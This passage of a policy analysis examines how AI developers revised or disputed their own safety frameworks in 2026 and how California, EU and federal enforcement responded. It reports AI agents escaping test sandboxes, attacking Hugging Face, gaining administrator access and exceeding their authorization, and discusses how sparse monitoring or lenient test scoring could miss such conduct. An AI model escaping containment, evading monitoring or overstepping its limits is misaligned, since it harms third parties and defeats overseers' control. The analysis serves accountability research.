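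The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When the group asked again, Google said it had run additional evaluations and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this new model all along.

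That inference is plausible but unproven. Even if it is right, Google may have tested the model as promised and failed only to publish the results. Outsiders could not tell, because they had only the spokesperson's word that the additional tests had taken place. OpenAI also relied on a disputed reading of its framework that month, calling the wording "ambiguous" to defend its release of GPT-5.3-Codex.

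### OpenAI's clause about its rivals

In April 2025, OpenAI added an exception that it did not yet need to the second version of its Preparedness Framework. The exception allowed OpenAI to lower its safeguards if another developer released a highly capable model without comparable protection. OpenAI reasoned that such a release would make severe harm more likely whatever OpenAI did, so its own safeguards would achieve less.

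To use the clause, OpenAI must confirm that the other developer's release has happened, announce the change, judge that it won't meaningfully add to the overall risk, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. The announcement would let outsiders see the change and argue about it. But OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met the conditions, and the last one still allows a large reduction in safeguards. If a competitor's safeguards blocked 50% of dangerous requests and OpenAI's blocked 95%, OpenAI could drop to 55% and still meet that condition.

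There is a reasonable case for such a clause. If anyone can already get dangerous help from another company's model, refusing the same help may inconvenience legitimate users while protecting almost nobody. The argument is much weaker when the other model is expensive, hard to obtain or likely to be withdrawn, because a second model without safeguards would give more people access to that help.

If several developers adopted similar clauses, the least careful company could lower the standard for all of them. Stelling and colleagues warn about this in general terms, noting that several frameworks measure risk relative to competitors. Each company would still have complied with its own framework.

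### Anthropic's revision of February 2026

Anthropic went further and dropped a central promise from its Responsible Scaling Policy, according to Gallagher, in version 3.0, released in February 2026. The company had said it would pause if a model reached a dangerous capability before the matching safeguards were ready.

Gallagher quotes two people at Anthropic who explained why. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, told TIME that Anthropic couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgments under that pressure.

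Karnofsky's point matters because developers grade their own tests. A company that would have to stop work if it found a dangerous capability has a strong reason not to find one. If it avoided finding one, outsiders would see an ordinary test result and wouldn't know the company had broken a promise. The public might then learn more from a company that admits it won't pause than from one whose promise to pause distorts its tests.

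Kaplan's reason is less reassuring, because a promise to pause makes a difference only when a company has a strong reason to keep going, and competition provides that reason. Anthropic could have foreseen this when it wrote the policy. Gallagher notes that Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient, because investors and suppliers of computing power wouldn't tolerate commitments that reduced their returns. If Anthropic, the company most associated with safety, drops its promise for this reason, its competitors' promises to pause are probably no more durable.

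The revision had little legal significance because Anthropic had already separated its legal duties from its voluntary policy by publishing a compliance framework just before California's law took effect. Gallagher describes the framework as much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, with tiers of risk but no binding safeguards attached to them.

Anthropic also kept a promise even though doing so was a burden. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with its stricter ASL-3 safeguards, although it hadn't established that the model had reached the threshold for them. Watchdogs look for failures, so their lists will tend to omit cases like this. But Anthropic could still release the model with the safeguards, which a pause would have prevented.

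### Why rewriting is the cheapest way out

Suppose a developer loses 40 on each new model by keeping a safety promise, mostly in sales lost during the delay. If it secretly breaks the promise, there is a 50% chance that someone finds out and it loses 30 in reputation, for an average loss of 15 per model. If it openly rewrites the promise and gives its reasons, everyone finds out, but it loses only 10, once. Over five models, the developer loses 200 by keeping the promise, 75 on average by secretly breaking it, and 10 by rewriting it.

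Breaking the promise can still be the least damaging option for a developer when only one model is involved. If the chance of exposure were 20%, the expected damage from a breach would be 6, compared with 10 from revising the promise. But two breaches would bring the damage to 12, so a developer that expects to face the same problem again does better to revise. Reading the promise narrowly also does less damage than an obvious breach, because the public has to follow an argument about wording, but the developer must win that argument again with each release.

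The numbers are invented, but openly changing a promise should usually cost a developer less than breaking it, because an honest announcement doesn't deceive investors or consumers.

AI developers can rewrite their safety frameworks so easily mainly because nobody can refuse the changes. A company that wants to change a contract usually needs the other party's consent, and a bank can demand better terms before it relaxes a loan's conditions. A safety framework is a promise to the public, which has no one to negotiate for it. The governments that received the Seoul commitments cannot veto a company's revisions either.

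A notice period would make rewriting a promise more expensive, but only if someone also punished breaches. Suppose a revision took effect a year after the developer announced it, and the developer planned to release two models in that year. Keeping the old promise during that year would cost 80, while breaking it would cost 30 at the original chance of exposure. The developer would therefore announce the revision and ignore the old promise until the revision took effect.

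### The Joint Commitment of September 2026

The newest voluntary promise followed a summer in which AI models broke into other organizations' computers. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a short agreement with President Trump. Duball calls it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, while other reports call it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, after the administration's preferred term for AI. Microsoft, an original signatory in 2023, did not sign.

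*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of control that the agreement asks for. Companies should monitor what their models can do and whether the models behave as intended, both during training and after release. An internal team and an independent external auditor or evaluator should each check that this monitoring works. An independent committee of the board should receive reports from the other three layers and make sure the company fixes the problems found.

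Trump called the agreement "morally binding", and Duball notes that the White House announced no means of enforcing it. Trump's list of agencies that could deal with misuse of AI included the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA but not the Federal Trade Commission, which would be the most likely to act if a signatory misled consumers about its compliance.

The signatories disagreed about what they had achieved. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the agreement only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The agreement leaves room for later laws, but if legislators treat it as a substitute for them, companies will have one less reason to keep it.

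The original agreement had no deadlines. On 3 December the administration's AI task force met the companies and set some, which are listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in the Jerusalem Post, quotes the White House as saying the companies "will aim to" have a board committee review their compliance by the same date.

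These deadlines make the new promises easier to check than those of 2023. Anyone can ask on 1 January whether a company has hired an auditor, and a company that hasn't will find it hard to use vague wording as an excuse. The quality of the audit will be much harder to judge. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could meet its own deadline by hiring a firm to examine a small part of its controls. Since it writes its own minimum standards, it could also choose ones it already meets.

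*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) applies a test of accountability with three conditions. Someone must be able to observe what an organization does, a competent body must be able to demand an explanation, and that body must be able to impose consequences. The external auditor could observe the company, and the board committee could demand an explanation. The committee could also impose consequences inside the company, for example by pressing for a manager's dismissal. But its members are company directors, and they would have to decide whether to delay a release that investors are waiting for.

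The Joint Commitment calls for an independent auditor, but each company hires its own, as Gujarat's polluting plants did. Mascellino says the auditor reports to the board and doesn't mention reports to a regulator or the public. A company could therefore keep an auditor's finding of a serious failure secret without breaking any of the four commitments.

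## What changed when the promises became enforceable in 2026

Until the end of 2025, no statute punished an AI developer for ignoring its own safety framework. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and the European Commission could fine developers from 2 August. For some promises, the chance of enforcement therefore rose from roughly zero within a year. How developers responded is the closest available evidence of how they might act if enforcement became less likely.

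### Separate documents for the law

Both Anthropic and OpenAI wrote new documents as their binding frameworks under SB 53. Shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic announced that its Frontier Compliance Framework would cover SB 53 and other regulations, while its older Responsible Scaling Policy would remain "our voluntary safety policy". OpenAI says its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is designed to meet "baseline legal requirements" in California and the European Union. The company keeps its older Preparedness Framework for its own approach, including practices that go beyond the law.

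The law itself gives companies a reason to keep extra promises out of the binding document. A developer that promises an extra safeguard there risks a penalty for falling short, while the same promise in a voluntary document earns much the same goodwill without that risk. This reason grows stronger as enforcement becomes more likely. There are innocent reasons too. OpenAI points out that its own framework may define catastrophic risk differently from the law and doesn't depend on legal thresholds for computing power.

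OpenAI's binding document covers at least as broad a range of topics as its Preparedness Framework. It deals with cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, while the Midas Project says the Framework has no assessment for loss of control. For most of these risks, OpenAI sets out three tiers of capability. For example, a model reaches the second tier for biological and chemical weapons if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, and the third if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one.

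The document is much less specific about what OpenAI must do. It doesn't say which safeguards each tier requires. OpenAI promises "appropriate" safeguards and promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable levels", but it doesn't define those levels. It uses a "holistic judgment" of the evidence to decide whether a model has reached a threshold. The manipulation category has no tiers yet, and most of the loss-of-control tiers are "exploratory". OpenAI could therefore place a model in the highest tier for cyberattacks, judge its own safeguards sufficient and release the model without breaking the framework.

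Under the framework, OpenAI assesses the risks of models it has released, but only "in some cases" those of models it uses internally. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July ran on experimental models, so OpenAI's binding rules may have barely covered the testing that led to the attack.

Some of the framework's statements about security are more specific. OpenAI writes that it encrypts model weights and runs models in sandboxes (isolated computing environments) with outgoing connections restricted by default. An investigator could check both claims. But even a specific claim can be hard to use against a company. The agents' escape from a sandbox in July proves that the sandbox was inadequate, but it doesn't prove that OpenAI lied about having one.

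Anthropic's compliance framework, which Gallagher also found thin, covers similar topics, including sabotage by AI systems. When Anthropic announced the framework, it argued that SB 53 would stop companies from abandoning their commitments "quietly" as competition intensified. About two months later, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. But that promise was in its voluntary document, so SB 53 probably wouldn't have required the company to explain why.

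A company that falsely claimed to have followed its voluntary policy could still face a penalty, because SB 53 bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk wherever a developer makes them. California may also ask for more detailed frameworks. Ziosi and colleagues list the level of detail among the choices the state has to make as it puts the law into practice.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

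The first public accusation under SB 53 came five weeks after the law took effect. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February. OpenAI wrote in its safety report, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, that this was the first launch it was treating as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, complained that this grade should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, such as a model deceiving its developer or hiding its abilities. The group said OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

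OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intention in the safety report. It also said the model had not shown such autonomy in tests, and its internal safety advisers supported that conclusion. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, answered that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him.

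OpenAI was more cautious about cybersecurity than about long-range autonomy, the two halves of this test. It had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High threshold for cybersecurity, but treated it as though it did. It also had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, but concluded from substitute tests that the model fell short. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led the world on benchmarks of autonomous work.

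OpenAI could easily have avoided the dispute by rewriting the sentence at issue before the release, because SB 53 lets developers revise their frameworks. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" for this reason. Courts usually read an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it, but a safety framework isn't a contract, so it is unclear whether a judge would apply the same rule.

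California's attorney general did not announce a case. His office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but couldn't confirm or deny an investigation. This gave other developers only weak evidence of how likely enforcement was, because a regulator would have said the same thing whether it was preparing a case or ignoring the complaint.

The argument resumed after the attack on Hugging Face. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…* (2026) reports that some experts questioned whether OpenAI had properly implemented its misalignment safeguards for models in large-scale internal use, the same safeguards at issue in February. Those safeguards might not have prevented the attack, which began in a research environment.

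In February, the Midas Project treated the Preparedness Framework as the binding document. Since May, OpenAI's designated framework under SB 53 has been the Frontier Governance Framework, which doesn't include the disputed safeguard. If the same argument arose over a newer model, OpenAI could reply that the safeguard was voluntary.

### Missing risk tiers

The Midas Project's next complaint concerned the new document. According to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), the group found no risk tiers in OpenAI's reports on the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. It alleged that each of the three releases had broken the law.

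OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and the Frontier Governance Framework as an explanation of how its practices match particular laws. It had assessed GPT-5.6 and Astra under the Preparedness Framework and graded Astra "critical", the highest level, for cybersecurity.

For cybersecurity, then, the missing tier may matter little, because a reader who knows that Astra is "critical" can guess that it belongs in the top tier of the binding framework. The gap is more serious for loss of control. The Preparedness Framework covers AI that improves itself, which is one route to losing control, but the binding framework also has tiers for a model's ability to deceive people and evade monitoring. If OpenAI assessed its models against those tiers, its reports don't include the results.

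Whether this broke the law depends on what OpenAI had promised. Its framework is looser than Forlini's description of it as a commitment to assign every new model a tier in each category. OpenAI wrote that it estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and publishes "details" of its assessments when a model launches. It never explicitly promised to publish a tier. But it wrote that it currently estimates the probability and severity of loss-of-control risks, and SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of the assessments they carry out under their frameworks. OpenAI should therefore have summarized its assessment somewhere, unless it didn't do one. In that case, it would have to argue that an assessment wasn't appropriate or practicable, which would be odd given that its agents were escaping from tests that summer.

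The penalty would probably be small. The maximum would be $3 million if a court counted one violation for each release, or $12 million if it counted each of the four missing categories separately.

Outsiders noticed the missing tiers by comparing two public documents, so this kind of breach is already likely to be detected. It is uncertain whether the authority will act and whether a penalty would survive a challenge to such loose wording. California appears to have imposed no penalties under SB 53 in its first eleven months.

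### Older laws and larger remedies

State officials acted after the attack on Hugging Face, but SB 53 was of limited use to them because the attack fell below the law's reporting threshold, according to the state's account as reported by Pho. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation, served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026), and sued the company on 16 November.

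California's suit against OpenAI accuses the company of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards, according to the California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). The complaint also alleges that OpenAI deliberately removes protections from its models during experiments and failed to follow its own internal policies. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Attorney General Bonta wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. OpenAI replied that the suit seemed to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

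The complaint's title page cites California's unfair competition law and its public nuisance statute, not SB 53. SB 53 could still figure in the case, because the unfair competition law covers any unlawful business practice, including violations of other statutes. The allegation about internal policies would fit a claim based on an SB 53 violation.

These older laws offer remedies that SB 53 lacks. A judge who found that OpenAI's testing was a public nuisance could order it to change how it tests models. The unfair competition law limits civil penalties to $2,500 per violation, but courts can count each misleading statement as a separate violation, so 10,000 statements could cost $25 million. The legal penalty for careless conduct may be much larger than SB 53's cap suggests. These laws would also still apply if Congress overrode only the state laws written specifically for AI. But they work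 best after something has gone visibly wrong, so a developer that skipped a promised test and had no accident would have less to fear from a nuisance suit.

Private groups can also sue under the unfair competition law. On 12 November, four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. They ask for a court order, not money, in the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, which cites incidents at more than one developer, including unauthorized access to an Australian government health database and a false tip to the Philadelphia police.

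Private plaintiffs under this law must show that they lost money or property, which may be difficult for groups mainly concerned about a future catastrophe. If they succeed, though, enforcement in California will no longer depend on one elected official. The suit also relies heavily on the companies' own warnings, including a stock-market filing in which Anthropic told investors that a catastrophic AI incident might exceed what the whole insurance industry could cover. Companies that expect their warnings to be quoted in lawsuits have a reason to write fewer of them, although securities law gives companies that sell shares a reason to keep disclosing serious risks.

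The Federal Trade Commission has also used its older authority over unfair and deceptive practices. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the agency confirmed the subpoenas in mid-October, as part of an investigation it had begun that summer. The agency reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) reports that later that month the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic warned that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models. An investigation can thus impose costs on a company even if it never ends in a sanction, and the compliance condition leaves out those costs.

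### Europe and the research exemption

The European Commission has more direct authority over these incidents, but it has to show that its rules cover them. In October it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about the breaches and whether they had affected organizations in the EU. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission could open formal proceedings in December or January. On 6 December the Commission was still saying publicly that it had only requested information and was assessing the replies.

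Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) identifies the main legal question as whether the AI Act covers models that escape from a test. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market. If read broadly, this exemption would put both companies' incidents outside the Act.

The Commission can reasonably answer that the Act requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks that may arise from a model's development, release or use. The duty to address development risks would mean little if the exemption covered everything a company did before release. The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions. An investigator could argue that the tests became real-world tests when the agents reached the internet, although neither company intended this. People familiar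 with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that it might treat the incidents as failures of risk assessment during internal research. Stanciuc notes that legal experts had questioned in October whether the Act reaches that far.

Timing also complicates enforcement, because Anthropic's first three incidents and the attack on Hugging Face all happened before the Commission could fine anyone. The Commission would have a stronger case if it found that a company's risk assessment was still inadequate after 2 August.

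The outcome matters for other developers too. If the exemption covers escapes from internal tests, developers will face little EU enforcement over some of their most dangerous work, even if the Commission hires more inspectors. If it doesn't, they will face fines of up to 3% of annual turnover for the kind of activity that OpenAI's binding framework covers only "in some cases".

### OpenAI's pauses

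OpenAI's conduct changed after July. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful behavior, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the company was revising its Preparedness Framework because Astra had come close to the "critical" threshold for cyberattacks. New monitoring was adding about 20% to computing costs.

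OpenAI may have rewritten its rules at that moment because the attack showed they were too weak, or because it wanted rules that would let it release a model it was about to grade "critical". The expensive monitoring suggests that it did more than loosen its standards. But it released Astra with the critical grade within weeks, so the threshold didn't prevent the release.

A longer list of changes followed a second incident. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes how the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and OpenAI continually uses its strongest models to test the containment. A central system can cut off a training job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

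OpenAI also introduced safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Its staff must review a model before it moves from research to use within the company, and again before release. The first review matters because the attack on Hugging Face happened well before any release decision. However, OpenAI still writes and judges the safety cases itself, so they make its reasoning easier to criticize only if outsiders can read them.

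At the end of September, OpenAI canceled the planned release of a new Astra model. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorization (Parks, 2026, *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns*). Canceling a release gives competitors an opening, so this is better evidence of restraint than disclosing an old incident. But the cancellation also served OpenAI's commercial interest, since customers wouldn't want an agent that ignores the limits they set.

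The company's lobbying changed as well. In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) also links the request to the attack. OpenAI may have concluded that the law was too weak. It may also have expected stricter rules anyway and wanted to help write them, or wanted its competitors to bear the same costs.

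Stricter rules were becoming more likely. In September, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed in 2024, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The resulting recommendations, which Newsom released on 18 November, would have the state rather than companies set baseline standards, and would require independent testing during training as well as before release. They would also let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and limit AI systems that design their own successors. Most of this would need new legislation, but Newsom has already signed laws that set up a framework for independent verifiers and a state register of AI auditors.

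### Why the causes can't be separated

OpenAI became more cautious in September 2026, but too much happened at once to credit enforcement for the change. Newsom issued his order by 18 September. OpenAI stopped training on 20 September, and news of the breach of an Australian government website broke on 23 September. By the end of the month, Bonta had served his subpoena, OpenAI had dropped the Astra release, and six developers had signed the Joint Commitment with President Trump. Prominent safety researchers were also resigning during those weeks.

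The study of coal plants during the 2018–19 government shutdown could isolate the effect of enforcement because little else changed. A comparable study of OpenAI would need a developer that had the same incidents and press coverage but no investigation. The incidents also caused much of the enforcement. Bonta investigated because of the attack, which also drew press coverage and showed OpenAI's engineers where their containment was weak. Even if every change at OpenAI had followed a subpoena, the attack could have caused both the subpoena and the changes.

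The order of events offers some evidence that the attack on Hugging Face and its consequences did more to make companies careful than SB 53 had done alone. The law had been in force for more than six months when the attack became public. In that time, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and Google and OpenAI each released a model based on a disputed reading of its framework. The companies changed their documents, but there is little public sign that their conduct became more careful. OpenAI then paused some of its training within about a month of disclosing the attack.

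The comparison is still weak. No authority had ever enforced SB 53, so developers may have thought the chance of enforcement was close to zero in the first half of 2026. If so, their behavior in that period shows how companies respond to a law they don't expect anyone to enforce, not how they would respond to active enforcement. The comparison would also miss any improvements in testing or security that developers didn't make public.

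Fear of SB 53's capped penalties alone is unlikely to explain OpenAI's changes, given how much they may have cost. If the new monitoring applied to computing that cost $100 million, a 20% overhead would add $20 million. OpenAI had larger things to worry about, including an order to change its business, a loss of customers, stricter legislation and further attacks by its own agents. According to the California Attorney General, its agents had gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside the company. OpenAI would have had good reason to improve its containment even if no regulator existed.

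Anthropic may eventually provide a better comparison. It had similar incidents and received similar questions from the European Commission and the Federal Trade Commission, but California's November suit names only OpenAI. If OpenAI's practices improve faster than Anthropic's over the next year, the suit will be one plausible reason. But OpenAI also had the more serious attack, and two companies are too few to rule out other explanations.

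## Which commitments would weaken first

If enforcement weakened, AI developers would probably cut back first on safety work that is expensive, easy to suspend and hard for outsiders to see. The clearest example is monitoring the models they use internally. They would probably keep publishing safety frameworks for longer, though they might promise less in them. This prediction is based mostly on other industries, and the speed of the cuts would depend on why enforcement had weakened.

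### How enforcement could fall

Congress could override the state laws. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a bipartisan draft that would have done so for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A Senate draft from September would also override state AI laws, while letting the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

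A federal override of state AI laws looks less likely now than it did in the summer. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals from early December, including a revised bill from Trahan. None is law, and none would override stronger state laws. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects that November's midterm elections could bring a federal standard but won't end the patchwork of state rules.

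A federal law could reduce enforcement even if it looked stricter than California's. In June, OpenAI proposed that Congress adopt the main state requirements, add a compulsory government evaluation before release, and override state laws. Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that many of the necessary evaluation methods don't exist yet. If the override took effect before those methods were ready, developers would for a time answer to neither the states nor a working federal regulator. Under OpenAI's proposal, the evaluators couldn't block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the evaluators missed their deadline, so understaffing wouldn't delay releases.

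California's enforcement could also weaken without a change in the law if the attorney general had too few staff. His department estimated that a program of AI expertise would need 28 people and eventually cost $7 million a year, according to a California Legislature analysis of a bill, SB 69. Legislators held the bill in committee in August 2025 (CalMatters, *SB 69*). By February 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta was "beefing up" his office's expertise through an AI oversight program anyway, according to The Star's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). The estimate of 28 people was for the larger program, so it doesn't show how many people work on AI there now.

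ARI, an American advocacy group, notes that SB 53 provides no systematic way to verify compliance. The state therefore relies largely on tips. These would be less useful if the state lost technical staff, because it needs them to judge whether a safeguard was missing.

The European Commission's AI Office is larger, with over 140 employees, including more than 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that 36 people evaluate models. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* gives a combined total of 71 for the safety unit and the unit for regulation and compliance.

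DG CONNECT (2026), the Commission department that contains the office, expects to offer about 40 more contract posts during 2027. That would bring the two units to about 111 people if nobody left. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that Pour Demain, a think tank, recommends at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* describes earlier recruitment difficulties, so the office may not fill its new posts quickly.

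These numbers look generous compared with the two field supervisors who once oversaw nearly 500 American savings institutions. But bank supervisors could rely on established accounting rules, while the AI Office has to work out what a good safety evaluation is. It has at least started using its powers. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained those powers.

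Politicians could also tell an authority to hold back. The Federal Trade Commission is more exposed to this than California's attorney general, who is elected and doesn't answer to the president. The FTC is still investigating AI companies, but the president's 2025 order on foreign bribery immediately stopped most new bribery cases. The European Commission could hold back without announcing it, by not opening proceedings. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarizes New York Times reporting that commissioners were undecided about stricter regulation because it might do economic and geopolitical harm. There is no public sign that they have told the AI Office to stop.

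Finally, a court could rule that the AI Act's research exemption covers internal work. The Commission has not opened the proceedings that might lead to such a ruling, and lawyers disagree about whether the exemption applies. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) examines four readings of the Act that would cover models used only inside a company, and the objections to them. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) warns companies not to assume that in-house models are out of scope.

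That question matters because, according to OpenAI's technical report, a research model used only internally had the broadest confirmed role in the attack on Hugging Face. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch (2026) considers the attack reportable under the Act but warns that future incidents may not be. Meanwhile, the Commission is acting as though it has authority over internal testing. In *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, Constantin (2026) reports that the Commission has asked whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

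Developers would probably respond faster to a court ruling or a federal override, which they would hear about the same day, than to a staff shortage.

### Six kinds of commitment

The table lists six kinds of commitment in roughly the order they would weaken. Promises to hold back or pause a model come last only because developers have already weakened them.

| Commitment | Who outside can see a breach | Cost of keeping it | How fast a developer could drop it | Closest match in other industries |
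|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring models used internally | Almost nobody | High | Within hours | Coal plants during the 2018–19 shutdown |
| Finding and reporting incidents | Victims and whistleblowers, if they notice | Low for the report, possibly high for its consequences | Immediately | Self-reporting under the EPA's Audit Policy |
| Testing before release | Readers see results, but not how hard the testers tried | Moderate, including delay | From one model to the next | Auditors in Gujarat |
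| Securing model weights | Almost nobody, until a theft comes to light | High to build, lower to maintain | Days for access rules, longer for equipment | Coal plants after closer oversight ended |
| Publishing frameworks and model reports | Anyone | Low | At the next release | Water-quality reports in 2020 |
| Holding back or pausing a model | Anyone sees a release, but few see the evidence against it | Very high | In one decision | Savings institutions without supervisors |

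**Monitoring models used internally.** A developer could save a lot of money by reducing its internal monitoring without ending it. Suppose it spends $20 million a year checking everything its agents do, and the cost is proportional to the number of transcripts checked. Checking one in ten would save $18 million. The company could still truthfully say that it monitors its internal models, but it would have only a 10% chance of catching an incident that appeared in a single transcript. The coal plants probably did something similar when they turned down pollution controls while the inspectors were away.

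The comparison with a power plant is imperfect because its smoke mostly harms other people, while an uncontrolled agent can damage the developer's own systems. OpenAI learned this when its agents gained administrator-level access inside the company. Developers would therefore probably keep monitoring agents that can reach important internal systems and monitor less those that seem harmless. But activity that seems harmless can still cause incidents, as Anthropic's cybersecurity tests did in 2026.

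**Finding and reporting incidents.** Developers would probably still report incidents that a victim had noticed, since the news would come out anyway. They would have less reason to look for incidents that no victim had noticed. A developer could also narrow its definition of an incident. Khan notes that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks, officials still haven't settled which incidents companies must report.

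This prediction is less certain for Anthropic, which did its large search for incidents before any authority had penalized a developer for missing one. It might search again even if enforcement weakened.

A developer could weaken its commitment to testing before release by running the same tests but making them easier to pass. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) reports that when OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra's capabilities, it counted refusals as successes, on the assumption that the model could have done the tasks it refused. Suppose a model completes 30 of 100 dangerous tasks, refuses 50 and fails 20. It scores 80% under OpenAI's rule, but 30% if refusals count as failures. With a danger threshold of 50%, the model would need stronger safeguards only under OpenAI's rule.

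OpenAI made the cautious choice and disclosed it. A developer under less scrutiny could reverse the rule for its next model, and readers might not notice unless the developer explained the change. In Gujarat, auditors who depended on the plants for work tended to report pollution readings just below the legal limit. AI test results that clustered just below the developers' thresholds would be a similar warning sign.

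Developers can drop outside testing even faster. Anthropic did not give the UK's AI Security Institute access to its Mythos 5.1 model before release, according to Martino Lena, although its chief executive promised to bring in outside evaluators a few days later.

**Securing model weights.** Developers have their own reasons to stop thieves, and some protections last once they are built. Encryption is probably like the coal plants' "set it and forget it" equipment, which cost little to keep running. Rules about which employees can copy the weights would probably loosen first, because they slow down research every day. Protection against foreign governments may also weaken, since it is expensive and a skilled spy might steal a model without the company finding out.

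Frameworks and model reports cost little to publish compared with training a model, and anyone can see when one is missing. Developers would therefore probably keep publishing them, although many American facilities skipped their water-quality reports when the EPA relaxed its rules in 2020.

A developer is more likely to publish a thinner report than none. Khan points out that under OpenAI's proposed federal law, a developer would write its own report and decide what to redact. The annual audit would check whether the developer had followed its framework, not whether the report was complete.

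Weaker enforcement would undermine few firm promises to hold back or pause a model, because Anthropic has already dropped its promise to pause and most other frameworks are vague about when a company would stop. It could still make developers more willing to release a model with doubtful safeguards. The closest comparison is the savings institutions, which moved into riskier but mostly legal business once nobody was questioning their judgment.

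Martino Lena describes a recent decision of this kind. OpenAI reported that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor but released the model anyway, relying mainly on its alignment, meaning its tendency to behave as intended. The company said it would not accept a further loss of monitorability. If enforcement weakened, a later model that was even harder to monitor would test that promise.
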